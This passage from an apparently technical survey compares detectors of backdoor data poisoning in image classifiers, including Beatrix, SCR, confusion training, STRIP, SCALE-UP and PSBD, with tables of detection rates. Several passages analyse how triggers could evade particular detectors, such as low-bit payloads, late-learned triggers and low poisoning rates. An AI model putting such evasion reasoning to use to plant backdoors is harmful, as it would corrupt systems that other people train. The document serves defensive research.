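Their detector, Beatrix, measures this with a *Gram matrix*. A layer of a convolutional network has many channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern at every position in the image. The Gram matrix multiplies the responses of each pair of channels position by position and adds up the products. Suppose two channels have these responses at four positions:

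| | Channel A | Channel B | Average of A | Average of B | A × B, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Image with trigger | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A detector that looked only at each channel's average would find no difference, but the product falls from 8 to 0.

Beatrix also raises the responses to higher powers before multiplying them, which gives more weight to the strongest ones, and then takes the corresponding root. Ma and colleagues found that powers above the fourth hardly improved detection. With 512 channels and four powers, each image yields about 525,000 numbers. Nobody could estimate a covariance matrix of that size from 30 clean images per class, so Beatrix treats each number separately:

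1. For each number, compute the median and MAD over the clean images of the class.
2. If an inspected image's value lies more than 10 MADs from the median, record how far outside that range it is, relative to the limit.
3. Average these excesses over all the numbers to get the image's score.
4. Flag the image if its score is higher than, for example, 95% of those of clean images.

To find the target class, Beatrix then compares the flagged and unflagged images within each class, using a statistical test that doesn't assume the data are normally distributed.

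The main trial used an attack in which a neural network creates a separate trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image doesn't work on any other. The table gives the F1 score for identifying target classes, which combines the share of target classes found with the share of flagged classes that are targets.

| Dataset and trigger | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
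| Traffic signs, same trigger in every image | 92.5% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Traffic signs, different triggers | 11.1% | 36.9% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, same trigger in every image | 79.1% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, different triggers | 42.1% | 47.1% | 90.9% |

The gap is too large to be explained by chance, although the last row comes from only ten poisoned networks. In the rows with different triggers, the attacker also controls the training, so those rows are weaker evidence about a contributor who supplies only images.

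Beatrix also identified the target class of an ISSBA attack among 200 classes of ImageNet photographs. But at ISSBA's original poisoning rate, counting the images with each label would have identified the same class.

A defender can use Beatrix without knowing the poisoning rate but needs clean images for every class. In one test, eight images per class were enough. Beatrix tolerated five poisoned images among 30 but became unreliable with more. Like SCAn, it finds target classes by comparing them with the others, which doesn't work if every class is a target. Ma and colleagues found that the raw test statistic was still unusually high for most classes in that case, so a defender who had values from clean networks for comparison could notice the attack.

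Later detectors use more sources of evidence. Yang and colleagues describe FLARE as searching the features of several layers for the combination that best separates the images into two groups, without needing any clean images. AGPD does need clean images. It screens the classes and then the images using the geometry of gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to small changes in its features.

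### Rebuilding each image from clean ones

Yang and colleagues based their method, SCR, on the idea that a class average is a poor standard of comparison for an unusual but clean image. For example, the features of a bird photographed from below may be far from the average for birds. SCR therefore builds a separate standard for each image by mixing the features of clean images from the same class.

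**Step 1: rebuild.** For an image with features h, find the weights αⱼ that minimise

‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²

where the hⱼ are the features of the clean reference images. The weights can't be negative and have to add up to 1. The λ term discourages putting too much weight on a few references.

**Step 2: take the residual.** Subtract the rebuilt features from the real ones. What remains is whatever the clean images couldn't explain.

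Suppose a class has three reference images with the features (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), and λ is zero. The possible mixtures fill the triangle between them. A clean image at (2, 3) lies inside it, so SCR rebuilds it with no residual. If a trigger shifts the first feature by −5, that image moves to (−3, 3). The nearest mixture is (0, 3), and the residual is (−3, 0). The same trigger would move a clean image at (4, 1) to (−1, 1), leaving a residual of (−1, 0). The two residuals differ in length but point in the same direction.

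**Step 3: find a shared shift.** With thousands of features and only 30 references, clean images leave residuals too, so a large one isn't suspicious in itself. SCR looks for a direction that many residuals in the class have in common. It models them as a mixture of two bell curves:

(1 − π) N(0, I) + π N(u, I)

The first is centred at zero, the second is centred at an unknown shift u, and π is the share of images in the second. Expectation-maximisation, an iterative procedure, estimates π and u together.

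**Step 4: screen the classes.** SCR measures the length of u for each class. Only classes whose length is more than 10 MADs above the median go on to the next step, and SCR keeps every image in the others.

**Step 5: score the images.** In the remaining classes, SCR scores each image by the length of its residual along u. To set a threshold, SCR rebuilds each clean reference image from the other references and scores it the same way. With 30 references, the default threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the references' average score, which only 1% of clean images should exceed.

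Unlike spectral signatures and SPECTRE, SCR doesn't need an estimate of the poisoning rate. When Yang and colleagues ran it on three unpoisoned datasets, no class passed the screening, so it deleted nothing.

Each of their ablations replaces one part of the method. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images flagged. Both are averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets.

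| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
| Standard is the average of all references | 90.51% / 0.58% | 77.48% / 0.01% | 44.44% / 0.04% |
| Standard is the nearest reference | 18.13% / 0.16% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Standard is the average of the five nearest | 80.08% / 0.37% | 88.36% / 0.01% | 65.56% / 0.04% |
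| No screening of classes | 99.81% / 47.07% | 99.87% / 56.22% | 99.81% / 63.03% |
| Score is the whole residual's length | 70.23% / 0.72% | 15.97% / 0.02% | 25.48% / 0.03% |

Rebuilding each image individually clearly helps, especially on datasets with more classes. Scoring along the shared direction matters even more on those datasets, because the whole residual includes thousands of features unrelated to the trigger.

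Without class screening, SCR flags about half of all clean images, although its threshold should flag only 1%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to SCR fitting the direction u to the inspected images themselves. With thousands of features, there will always be some direction in which those images happen to be shifted, and the clean reference images, which weren't used to choose it, don't share that shift.

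The same problem must affect the class that does pass the screening. If all the false alarms fall in the target class, a false positive rate of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 means that SCR deletes about a fifth of that class's clean images. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have only 500 images per class, so even their much lower rates of 0.43% and 0.23% would mean deleting more than 40% of the target class's clean images. SCR is very good at finding the right class and catching the poisoned images in it, but its false positive rates are low mostly because it leaves the other classes alone.

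The damage is tolerable. After retraining, accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than if Yang and colleagues had removed exactly the poisoned images, but never more than 0.7 points below that of a network trained on the original clean data. However, a defender who wants to know which contributor supplied the poisoned images shouldn't treat every flagged file as evidence.

SCR needs more clean images as the number of classes grows. Detection was worse with very small reference sets and stopped improving at around the default of 30 images per class. This default requires 3,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, each equal to 6% of the size of the training set. The reference images must also actually be clean. If one contained the trigger, SCR could use it to rebuild the poisoned images, which would shrink the residual used to detect them.

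The class screening assumes a single target class. If there were several, the median and MAD would rise and each target would stand out less, as happened to SCAn with eight triggers. Turning off the screening to catch these targets would bring back the false alarms. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

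## Do poisoned images behave differently during training or under disturbance?

A network can also learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, and its predictions for them can change less when the image or the network is disturbed. This is because the network can rely on the trigger alone, whereas recognising a bird, for example, takes many weaker cues. Detectors that look for these effects don't need the poisoned images to form a separate group in the network's feature space.

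### Speed of learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss of clean and poisoned images separately. The loss fell faster for the poisoned images under all nine attacks. For six of them, the poisoned images' loss was almost zero after two epochs.

Simply picking out the images with the lowest loss early in training works badly, because many clean images are easy too. After 20 epochs of training on data with BadNets triggers, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned. Anti-backdoor learning therefore changes the training to hold the clean images back:

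1. For 20 epochs, replace each image's loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above γ, but pushes it back up once it falls below.
2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, raise the loss on the isolated images, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

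The default γ is a loss of 0.5, which means the network gives the image's labelled class a probability of about 61%. Clean images tend to stay near that loss. Poisoned images are pushed towards it too, but the network learns the trigger so quickly that their loss still falls well below γ. In BadNets tests on three datasets, every isolated image was poisoned.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69% without a clean reference set. But it is better at training a clean model than at identifying the poisoned images. When 5,000 images are poisoned and the method isolates 500, it can find at most a tenth of the poisoned ones. When Li, Koren and colleagues deleted the isolated images and trained a new network on the rest, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Isolating 20% of the dataset before retraining reduced the success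 rate to 11.21%, but at least half of the 10,000 deleted images must have been clean, since only 5,000 were poisoned.

Anti-backdoor learning can also fail against triggers that vary between images. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, which used lower poisoning rates, ISSBA, an attack with such triggers, still succeeded 99.6% of the time despite this defense.

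Measuring an image's loss only once also misses how the loss changed during training. An image whose loss dropped to 0.1 in the second epoch looks the same at epoch 20 as one whose loss fell to that value gradually. Recording the loss after every epoch gives a *training trajectory*, which takes little extra computation because the training program computes the losses anyway. Yang and colleagues cite *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data? Nowhere to Hide Your Trajectory Spectrum!* (Gao, Peng and others, 2025) as an example of detection from training dynamics. In principle, trajectories could also expose a trigger that the network learns late, if the losses of many images in one class suddenly fell together.

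### Triggers that the network learns slowly

Low-bit triggers may well be learned late. In the earlier LSB experiments, a network needed 300 epochs of retraining to converge with a 200-character payload. That network had already learned the clean images, so the figure doesn't apply directly to training from scratch. Still, a trigger that takes close to 300 epochs to learn would have no effect on the loss at epoch 20, when anti-backdoor learning isolates suspected poisoned images.

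Until the network learns the payload, a truck labelled "bird" has a high loss, like any other mislabelled image. If anti-backdoor learning isolated the images with the lowest loss at this stage, it would select easy clean images and then train the network to misclassify them, while the backdoor formed undisturbed. It would be better at this stage to inspect the images with the highest loss, as Tsipras and colleagues did.

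However, someone who only contributes images can't choose the number of epochs. If the victim trains for 100 epochs, a trigger that needs 300 will probably fail even without a defence. The dangerous triggers are those that the network learns after the isolation step but before training ends. Nobody knows how many low-bit triggers the network would learn in that period, since none of the ten attacks that Li, Koren and colleagues tested hides its trigger in the low bits. The result for SIG is mildly reassuring, because the network learned that attack's brightness wave more slowly than most triggers, yet the defence reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.09%.

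### Confusion training

Confusion training, the method that *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* proposes, makes the clean images hard to learn on purpose:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the normal way.
2. Continue training on pairs of batches. One comes from the suspect dataset with its labels unchanged. The other comes from a clean reference set, with a random wrong label for each image.
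3. Draw new wrong labels at every step, so that the network can't memorise them.
4. Flag the images in the suspect dataset whose labels the network still predicts.

The loss for each pair of batches is

(ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) ℓ(mislabelled batch)) / λ

with λ greater than 2, so the mislabelled images count for more. Suppose the suspect dataset contains ordinary dogs labelled "dog". The mislabelled batches keep presenting other dogs as ships, cats or frogs, which destroys the connection between dogs and their label. None of those images contains the trigger, so nothing disturbs the connection between the trigger and "bird".

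The method repeats this for several rounds, each time dropping the images with the highest loss. Poisoned images make up a growing share of the remaining set, which strengthens the backdoor for the next round. Finally, the method searches for the target class and keeps only the flagged images in classes that look suspicious.

Given 2,000 clean images, confusion training found at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, including 96.5% for WaNet and all of them for ISSBA and SIG. It wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. On the full ImageNet training set of 1.3 million images, it found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in three attacks with visible or blended triggers and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the clean ones.

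Reducing the clean reference set to 250 images raised the false positive rate to as much as 21.4%. Among the networks tested, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 often failed, apparently because they are harder to train.

Yang and colleagues later found more serious failures. With 30 clean images per class (300 for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100), confusion training found none of the BppAttack images on either dataset, and none of the images from Adap-Blend, a blending attack with cover samples, on CIFAR-10. The original experiments had found 92.7% of the Adap-Blend images with only 250 clean images, so the size of the reference set can't fully explain the failures. In the failed BppAttack test on CIFAR-10, the method still flagged 1.56% of the clean images, or about 770, which suggests that its final step picked the wrong class.

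A low-bit trigger that the network learns slowly should cause less trouble here than in anti-backdoor learning, because the first step is a complete training run. But the network also has to keep recognising the trigger while the mislabelled batches disrupt everything else it has learned, and it may not do so if the trigger is faint. This also seems to be untested.

### Blending an image with others

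The remaining tests leave the training alone and disturb the finished network or its inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, describe STRIP, the earliest of these, as blending each suspect image with several clean ones and measuring the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i. If the network spreads its prediction evenly over ten classes, H is 2.30. If it gives one class 99%, H is about 0.08. Blending a frog image with images of a ship, a horse and a car should produce varied, uncertain predictions. If the network classifies every blend as "bird" with high confidence, the original image probably contains a trigger.

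STRIP works for a bright patch, which remains visible when images are blended. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, it detected every BadNets image on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of about 10%. It detected only 4.3% of the WaNet images, fewer than random flagging would have found. For ISSBA, its detection rate averaged 67.4% over three runs with a standard deviation of 45.8 points, so it must have missed most of the images in at least one run.

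Blending probably hides low-bit payloads as well. In the earlier toy calculation, a payload that filled the lowest bit plane raised an image's score by 1,536. Averaging the image with an unrelated one halves the increase to 768, midway between the typical scores of clean and poisoned images. A network with its threshold there would miss the trigger in about half of the blends.

### Multiplying the pixel values

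*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests an image by brightening it. The method makes five copies, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum, then counts how many copies get the same prediction as the original. A triggered image should keep its label more often than a clean one. The test needs only the predicted labels, so it works even on a model that someone else hosts.

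Guo and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP averaged 0.928 over six attacks, with 0.918 for WaNet and 0.945 for ISSBA. STRIP scored below 0.5 on both of those attacks. They also prove that triggered images keep the target label under scaling, but only for a simplified network and as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, which gives little reason to expect the same when 1% of a dataset is poisoned.

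The method was less reliable when Li, Chen and colleagues applied it to training images. On traffic signs, it found an average of 45.4% of the poisoned images while flagging 33.8% of the clean ones. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports similar scores for 20 images with and without its trigger, but that backdoor comes from a modified network rather than poisoned data.

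Neither low-bit payloads nor reduced colour depth were among the six attacks in the original tests, but simple arithmetic shows what scaling does to them. These are three pairs of values that differ only in the last bit:

| Original values | × 3 | × 5 | × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 21 | 60 and 63 | 100 and 105 | 220 and 231 |
| 50 and 51 | 150 and 153 | 250 and 255 | 255 and 255 |
| 142 and 143 | 255 and 255 | 255 and 255 | 255 and 255 |

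Scaling erases the payload in bright areas and amplifies it in dark ones. If pixel values are evenly spread, multiplying them by n leaves about 1/n of the pixels below the cutoff, each with n times the original difference, so the payload's total contribution to the score stays at about 1,500. The picture's own variation grows with the square root of n, from 550 to about 950 at a factor of 3 and 1,800 at a factor of 11. At a factor of 11, the variation is larger than the payload's contribution, which was nearly three times the variation before scaling.

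This estimate is rough, since cutting off bright values also limits the variation. But an image with an LSB trigger could easily lose its target label under scaling, as a clean image loses its own, and SCALE-UP would then miss the poisoned image.

The effect on BppAttack is harder to predict. Its 32 levels are about 8 steps apart, so a factor of 3 spreads the dark levels about 25 steps apart and turns faint dithering into obvious grain, while the grain in bright areas disappears. At a factor of 11, only the values 0, 88, 176 and 255 remain. But a clean image is also reduced to at most 25 values per colour channel and might start to resemble a triggered one. If the network then classified a clean frog as a bird, the changed label would correctly mark the frog as clean, but clean birds would keep their label and look poisoned. Only an experiment could show which effect dominates.

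### Switching off units at random

PSBD disturbs the network instead of the image. It uses *dropout*, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but Li, Chen and colleagues turn it on when the finished network makes predictions. The score for an image is

P(c) − average of P(c) with dropout

where c is the class that the network predicts without dropout and P(c) is its probability. The average covers three runs. Suppose a clean frog has a probability of 0.98 without dropout and 0.10 on average with it. Its score is 0.88. A triggered image that goes from 0.99 to 0.97 scores 0.02. Low scores are suspicious.

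With enough dropout, predictions for clean CIFAR-10 images nearly always shifted from their own class to the target class in the BadNets and WaNet tests. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that training on the trigger creates strong paths through the network to the target class, and that these determine the prediction once the detail needed to recognise the image is gone. Poisoned images already follow those paths, so their predictions hardly change.

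The defender has to choose the dropout rate without knowing which images are poisoned. PSBD searches for a rate at which the predicted class changes for about 80% of clean validation images but for a much smaller share of the whole training set. It then flags every training image whose score is below the 25th percentile of the validation images' scores.

On CIFAR-10, where most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training set, PSBD found an average of 99.4% of the poisoned images, including all of those from WaNet and ISSBA. It also flagged 13.6% of the clean images. Many of these false alarms probably come from the target class, "bird", because the model's predictions for clean birds would stay the same if its predictions for everything else shifted to "bird". Birds make up about a tenth of CIFAR-10, which would account for most of the 13.6%.

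Clean-label attacks can defeat PSBD. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that it flagged only 2.6% of images poisoned by SIG, a clean-label attack, but 19.28% of clean images. They gave PSBD 300 clean images instead of the 2,500 used in the original tests, which may have contributed to the poor result. But with the same 300, it caught 96.8% of the BppAttack images.

### Gradients, sharpness and influence

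Some newer detectors combine these ideas with the feature-based methods. One of them changes the training before applying Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between features. It uses *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for weights w that keep the loss low even after a small change ε:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), for all ε no longer than ρ

L is the training loss and ρ limits the size of the change. According to Yang and colleagues, this kind of training amplifies the activity related to the backdoor. Their tests show that it helps a great deal against some attacks and hurts against others:

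| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images found, Beatrix | Poisoned images found, with sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 96.6% |
| ISSBA, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 99.5% |
| Blending, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 72.8% |
| FTrojan, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 64.4% |
| BppAttack, CIFAR-100 | 2.6% | 93.5% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 14.4% | 32.2% |

AGPD, the detector that uses gradients, had even more uneven results. On CIFAR-10, it found 97.0% of BppAttack images and 98.4% of ISSBA images with almost no false alarms, but on Tiny ImageNet it found none of either. Like confusion training, AGPD first tries to identify the target class, and picking the wrong class would explain the failure on Tiny ImageNet.

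Another possible signal is *influence*, which is how much a model's behaviour would change if one image were missing from its training set. Retraining once per image takes far too much computation, so influence methods estimate the change from gradients. Backdoors are hard to detect this way because poisoned images can replace each other. In the anti-backdoor learning experiments, the attack success rate stayed at 100% even after 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images were deleted. Any single poisoned image must have had almost no influence on that rate, so a defender would have to measure the influence of whole groups.

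### Computing cost and clean images

Abbasi and colleagues note that filters that disturb each input slow down a model in use. Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of only about 5% for SCALE-UP when they processed the brightened copies together. Someone checking a training set has to run the test only once, so training the network usually takes more computation than the test.

| Method | Training | Further work per image | Clean images for CIFAR-10 |
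|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | 20 modified epochs to isolate suspects | None | None |
| Confusion training | One full run, then several more rounds | One prediction | 2,000, labels not needed |
| STRIP | One full run | One prediction per blend | A small set to blend in |
| SCALE-UP | One full run | Five predictions | None, or 1,000 to adjust for differences between classes |
| PSBD | One full run | Three predictions per dropout rate | 2,500, labels not needed |
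| AGPD | One full run | Gradients | 300 in the tests by Yang and colleagues |
| Beatrix with sharpness-aware training | One run, about twice as slow | Feature correlations | 300 in the same tests |

Five predictions for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images take about as much computing as two epochs of training. Confusion training takes the most computing of the methods in the table, but the defender can run it with a small network and then train a larger one on the cleaned data. In the ImageNet experiments, confusion training used a network with 11 million weights to clean the data for one with 150 million, and the attacks on the larger network never succeeded.

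Unlabelled clean images are easier to collect than labelled ones, but hidden triggers among them would harm some methods more than others. In confusion training, a triggered reference image would receive random labels, which would train the network to ignore the trigger. PSBD is probably less sensitive to such contamination. If 25 of its 2,500 validation images contained the trigger and got the lowest scores, the threshold would move only from the 25th percentile of the clean images to about the 24th.

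## Which detectors catch which hidden triggers?

Most detectors did well in their inventors' tests, but the tests differed in attacks, poisoning rates and numbers of clean images. The most useful direct comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who in November 2026 ran eight earlier detectors and their own, SCR, on the same poisoned datasets. They used twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and averaged ten runs of every test. They gave the detectors that need clean images 30 per class.

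The table shows the percentage of poisoned images each detector found for five hidden triggers. Beatrix appears a second time with sharpness-aware training (SAM). The second column gives the poisoning rate in the whole training set, then in the target class. The target-class rates for relabelled images assume those images came from other classes. A dash means SCAn picked the wrong class.

| Trigger | Set / class poisoned | PSBD | SCAn | Beatrix | Beatrix + SAM | FLARE | AGPD | Confusion training | SPECTRE | SCR |
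|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | | | | |
| BppAttack | 1% / 9% | 97 | – | 98 | 85 | 2 | 97 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| ISSBA | 5% / 33% | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 | 1 | 98 | 98 | 80 | 100 |
| FTrojan | 5% / 33% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| WaNet | 5% / 33% | 99 | 90 | 58 | 64 | 1 | 99 | 97 | 54 | 100 |
| SIG | 1% / 10% | 3 | – | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
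| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | | | | | |
| BppAttack | 1% / 50% | 98 | 99 | 3 | 94 | 94 | 95 | 0 | 93 | 100 |
| ISSBA | 5% / 83% | 100 | 100 | 6 | 71 | 100 | 0 | 88 | 83 | 100 |
| FTrojan | 5% / 83% | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
| WaNet | 1% / 50% | 56 | 100 | 14 | 32 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 27 | 100 |
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | | | | | | | | |
| BppAttack | 1% / 67% | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 82 | 100 |
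| ISSBA | 1% / 67% | 87 | 97 | 88 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| FTrojan | 5% / 91% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| WaNet | 1% / 67% | 4 | 98 | 6 | 51 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 68 | 100 |

The earlier detectors gave very uneven results. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix found 98% of the BppAttack images and confusion training found none. On CIFAR-100, Beatrix found under 3% of them, and on Tiny ImageNet both methods found nearly all. Yang and colleagues report little variation between their ten runs, so one unlucky run can't explain these differences. A defender who had tested Beatrix only on CIFAR-10 would have had no warning that it would miss nearly all the BppAttack images on CIFAR-100.

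Averaged across all the attacks, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on each dataset. The next best detectors were SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 (86%), Beatrix with SAM on CIFAR-100 (69%) and confusion training on Tiny ImageNet (87%).

SCR's lead is impressive, but its inventors ran the comparison, and nobody else appears to have repeated these tests yet. Confusion training had also looked very reliable in its own inventors' tests. SCR assumes a single target class, and all the attacks in the comparison have one, so the results don't show how well it detects attacks with multiple target classes.

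The detectors also had entirely clean reference images. Han and colleagues cite tests of five defences that rely on trusted images, all of which failed when less than 1% of those images were poisoned, or one or two images in a reference set of 300.

### When most of the target class is poisoned

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who relabels 5% of the dataset adds 2,500 images to a class of 500. The target class becomes about six times as large as any other, so a defender could find it by counting labels. Deleting the whole class would remove every poisoned image at a false positive rate of about 1%. PSBD got almost exactly the same result against ISSBA on CIFAR-100, finding 100% of the poisoned images and flagging 1.00% of the clean ones. SCR did better, flagging 0.44% of the clean images.

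SPECTRE's scores need even more caution, because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. In the same ISSBA test, SPECTRE found 82.9% of the poisoned images, but picking 2,500 of the roughly 3,000 images in the target class at random would find about 83%. Against WaNet on CIFAR-100, where half of the target class was poisoned, SPECTRE found 27%, while random picking would find 50%. SPECTRE looks for a minority that differs from the rest of the class, so it can easily flag the clean images instead when they are no longer the majority.

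SCAn has the opposite problem and can miss poisoned images when they make up a small share of the target class. It found at least 90% of the poisoned images in eleven of the table's thirteen rows, more than any other earlier detector, and flagged almost no clean images. The two rows where it failed are the only ones with 10% or less of the target class poisoned. This fits its known difficulty with small groups, although it did catch a blended trigger at the same low rate. A careful attacker would probably choose a low rate, so SCAn's good results on the two larger datasets aren't very reassuring.

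AGPD's failures are harder to explain, because low poisoning rates alone don't account for them. On CIFAR-100, AGPD caught BppAttack and WaNet with 1% of the training set poisoned but missed ISSBA and FTrojan at 5%. Yang and colleagues used lower rates than *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which introduced the method and mostly tested it at 10%.

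### Faint in the pixels, obvious in the features

Tajalli and colleagues, in their October 2026 study, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in pixels, features and weights. For pixels, one of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / r)

where r is the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value. A higher ratio means a fainter trigger. BppAttack scored 40.5 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a change of about 2.4 steps.

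The silhouette score is higher when the features of clean and poisoned images are further apart. The table gives results for two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned.

| Trigger | Typical pixel change, steps | Attack success, ResNet-18 | Silhouette, ResNet-18 | Attack success, vision transformer | Silhouette, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 13 | 100% | 0.51 | 100% | 0.26 |
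| Blending | 23 | 99.8% | 0.47 | 99.0% | 0.43 |
| WaNet | 7 | 98.5% | 0.38 | 22.1% | 0.20 |
| BppAttack | 2.4 | 99.8% | 0.50 | 3.5% | 0.17 |

In the ResNet-18, BppAttack images stood apart from clean ones almost as clearly as images with a visible patch. BppAttack also left a strong trace in the weights. It scored 21.0, compared with 16.2 for BadNets and 3.7 for blending, on a measure that combines how strongly a channel responds to the trigger with how much the channel can affect later layers.

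Of the ten attacks, BppAttack left the smallest trace in the pixels, Adap-Patch left the smallest in the features, and Grond, which was designed to hide in a network's weights, left the smallest there. This is a good reason to combine detectors that use pixels, features and weights. Attacks with smaller pixel changes tended to leave larger traces in the weights, but the correlation was weak (−0.24) and its confidence interval included zero.

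A distinct cluster doesn't guarantee detection, however. Tajalli and colleagues knew which images were poisoned when they computed the silhouette score, but a defender has to find the cluster without knowing which images are poisoned. BppAttack's score was slightly higher on CIFAR-100 (0.53) than on CIFAR-10, yet Beatrix caught it only on CIFAR-10. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because Tajalli and colleagues let the attacker control the training for BppAttack and WaNet.

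### Failed attacks also look stealthy

The last two columns of the table show why Tajalli and colleagues warn against judging stealth without checking attack success. On the vision transformer, BppAttack succeeded only 3.5% of the time, so there was hardly any backdoor to conceal. Without that success rate, the drop in its silhouette score to 0.17 could be mistaken for excellent concealment.

The silhouette score alone is inconclusive, because BadNets also scored lower on the transformer while still succeeding every time. The distance between the features of clean and triggered images distinguishes the two attacks more clearly. For BppAttack it fell from 1.91 on the ResNet-18 to 0.02 on the transformer, while for BadNets it rose from 2.01 to 2.72.

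To check whether their conclusions depended on failed attacks, Tajalli and colleagues excluded the 15 of their 76 test configurations with attack success rates below 60%. The same three attacks still left the smallest traces in pixels, features and weights. But only two Adap-Patch configurations remained, so the finding that it left the smallest traces in features is based on little data.

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by including only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. SIG passed that threshold only on CIFAR-10, so their results omit it for the other two datasets. Its absence there is no evidence about how easily a detector would catch it.

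If the network that a detector examines fails to learn the trigger, the detector will find nothing, even though the poisoned images are still in the dataset and another network might learn it from them. The transformer in these tests reached only 81% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95% for the ResNet-18, so a poorly trained network may be a particularly bad choice for an audit.

### Do other comparisons agree?

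In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve detectors with their own on datasets whose classes differ in size, so a large target class isn't suspicious. They kept one CIFAR-10 class large, shrank the other nine, and had the attacker relabel images from small classes as the large one. At a ratio of 100, the large class would have 5,000 images and the other nine would have 50 each.

The table gives the share of poisoned images found at a ratio of 2, then at a ratio of 100.

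| Detector | SIG | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 66.7% → 0% | 44.1% → 30.0% | 58.3% → 32.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 62.1% → 10.0% | 39.5% → 20.8% | 60.0% → 30.6% |
| Confusion training | 90.1% → 0% | 91.6% → 6.1% | 92.5% → 21.6% |
| SCALE-UP | 99.0% → 48.9% | 90.6% → 63.7% | 85.4% → 50.1% |
| RPP | 93.0% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 52.2% | 90.6% → 70.3% |

Lin and colleagues' method, RPP, adds random noise to an image and flags it if the network's predicted probabilities barely change. It tests each image separately, which probably explains why it works better with unequal classes than methods that depend on class statistics. It still missed almost half of the ISSBA images at the higher ratio.

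RPP also raises more false alarms than its theory predicts. With the settings used, the theoretical upper limit on the false positive rate is about 6%, but RPP flagged 8.8% of clean images in the WaNet test at a ratio of 2, and 24.9% at a ratio of 100. The theory assumes that the network behaves the same way on the clean calibration images and the inspected ones. That may not be true here, because the network was trained on the inspected images and its predictions are likely to be steadier on them.

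Confusion training is the only detector in both this comparison and the one by Yang and colleagues. At the lower ratio, it finds a similar share of poisoned images in both. For ISSBA on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report 98.2% and Lin and colleagues 91.6%. Their false alarm rates are much further apart, at 1.9% and 18.3%. The slight imbalance, the clean images or the training may explain the gap, and neither false alarm rate would be safe to plan around.

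Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, offer a partial explanation for the uneven results. They measured a backdoor's strength by how much its trigger changes the activity of the neurons most sensitive to it, then compared that with how well several detectors separated poisoned images from clean ones. The correlation was 0.71, so backdoor strength accounted for about half of the variation in detection. When they cut the poisoning rate from 5% to 1% and halved the strength of a blended trigger, average detection scores dropped from about 0.98 to around 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

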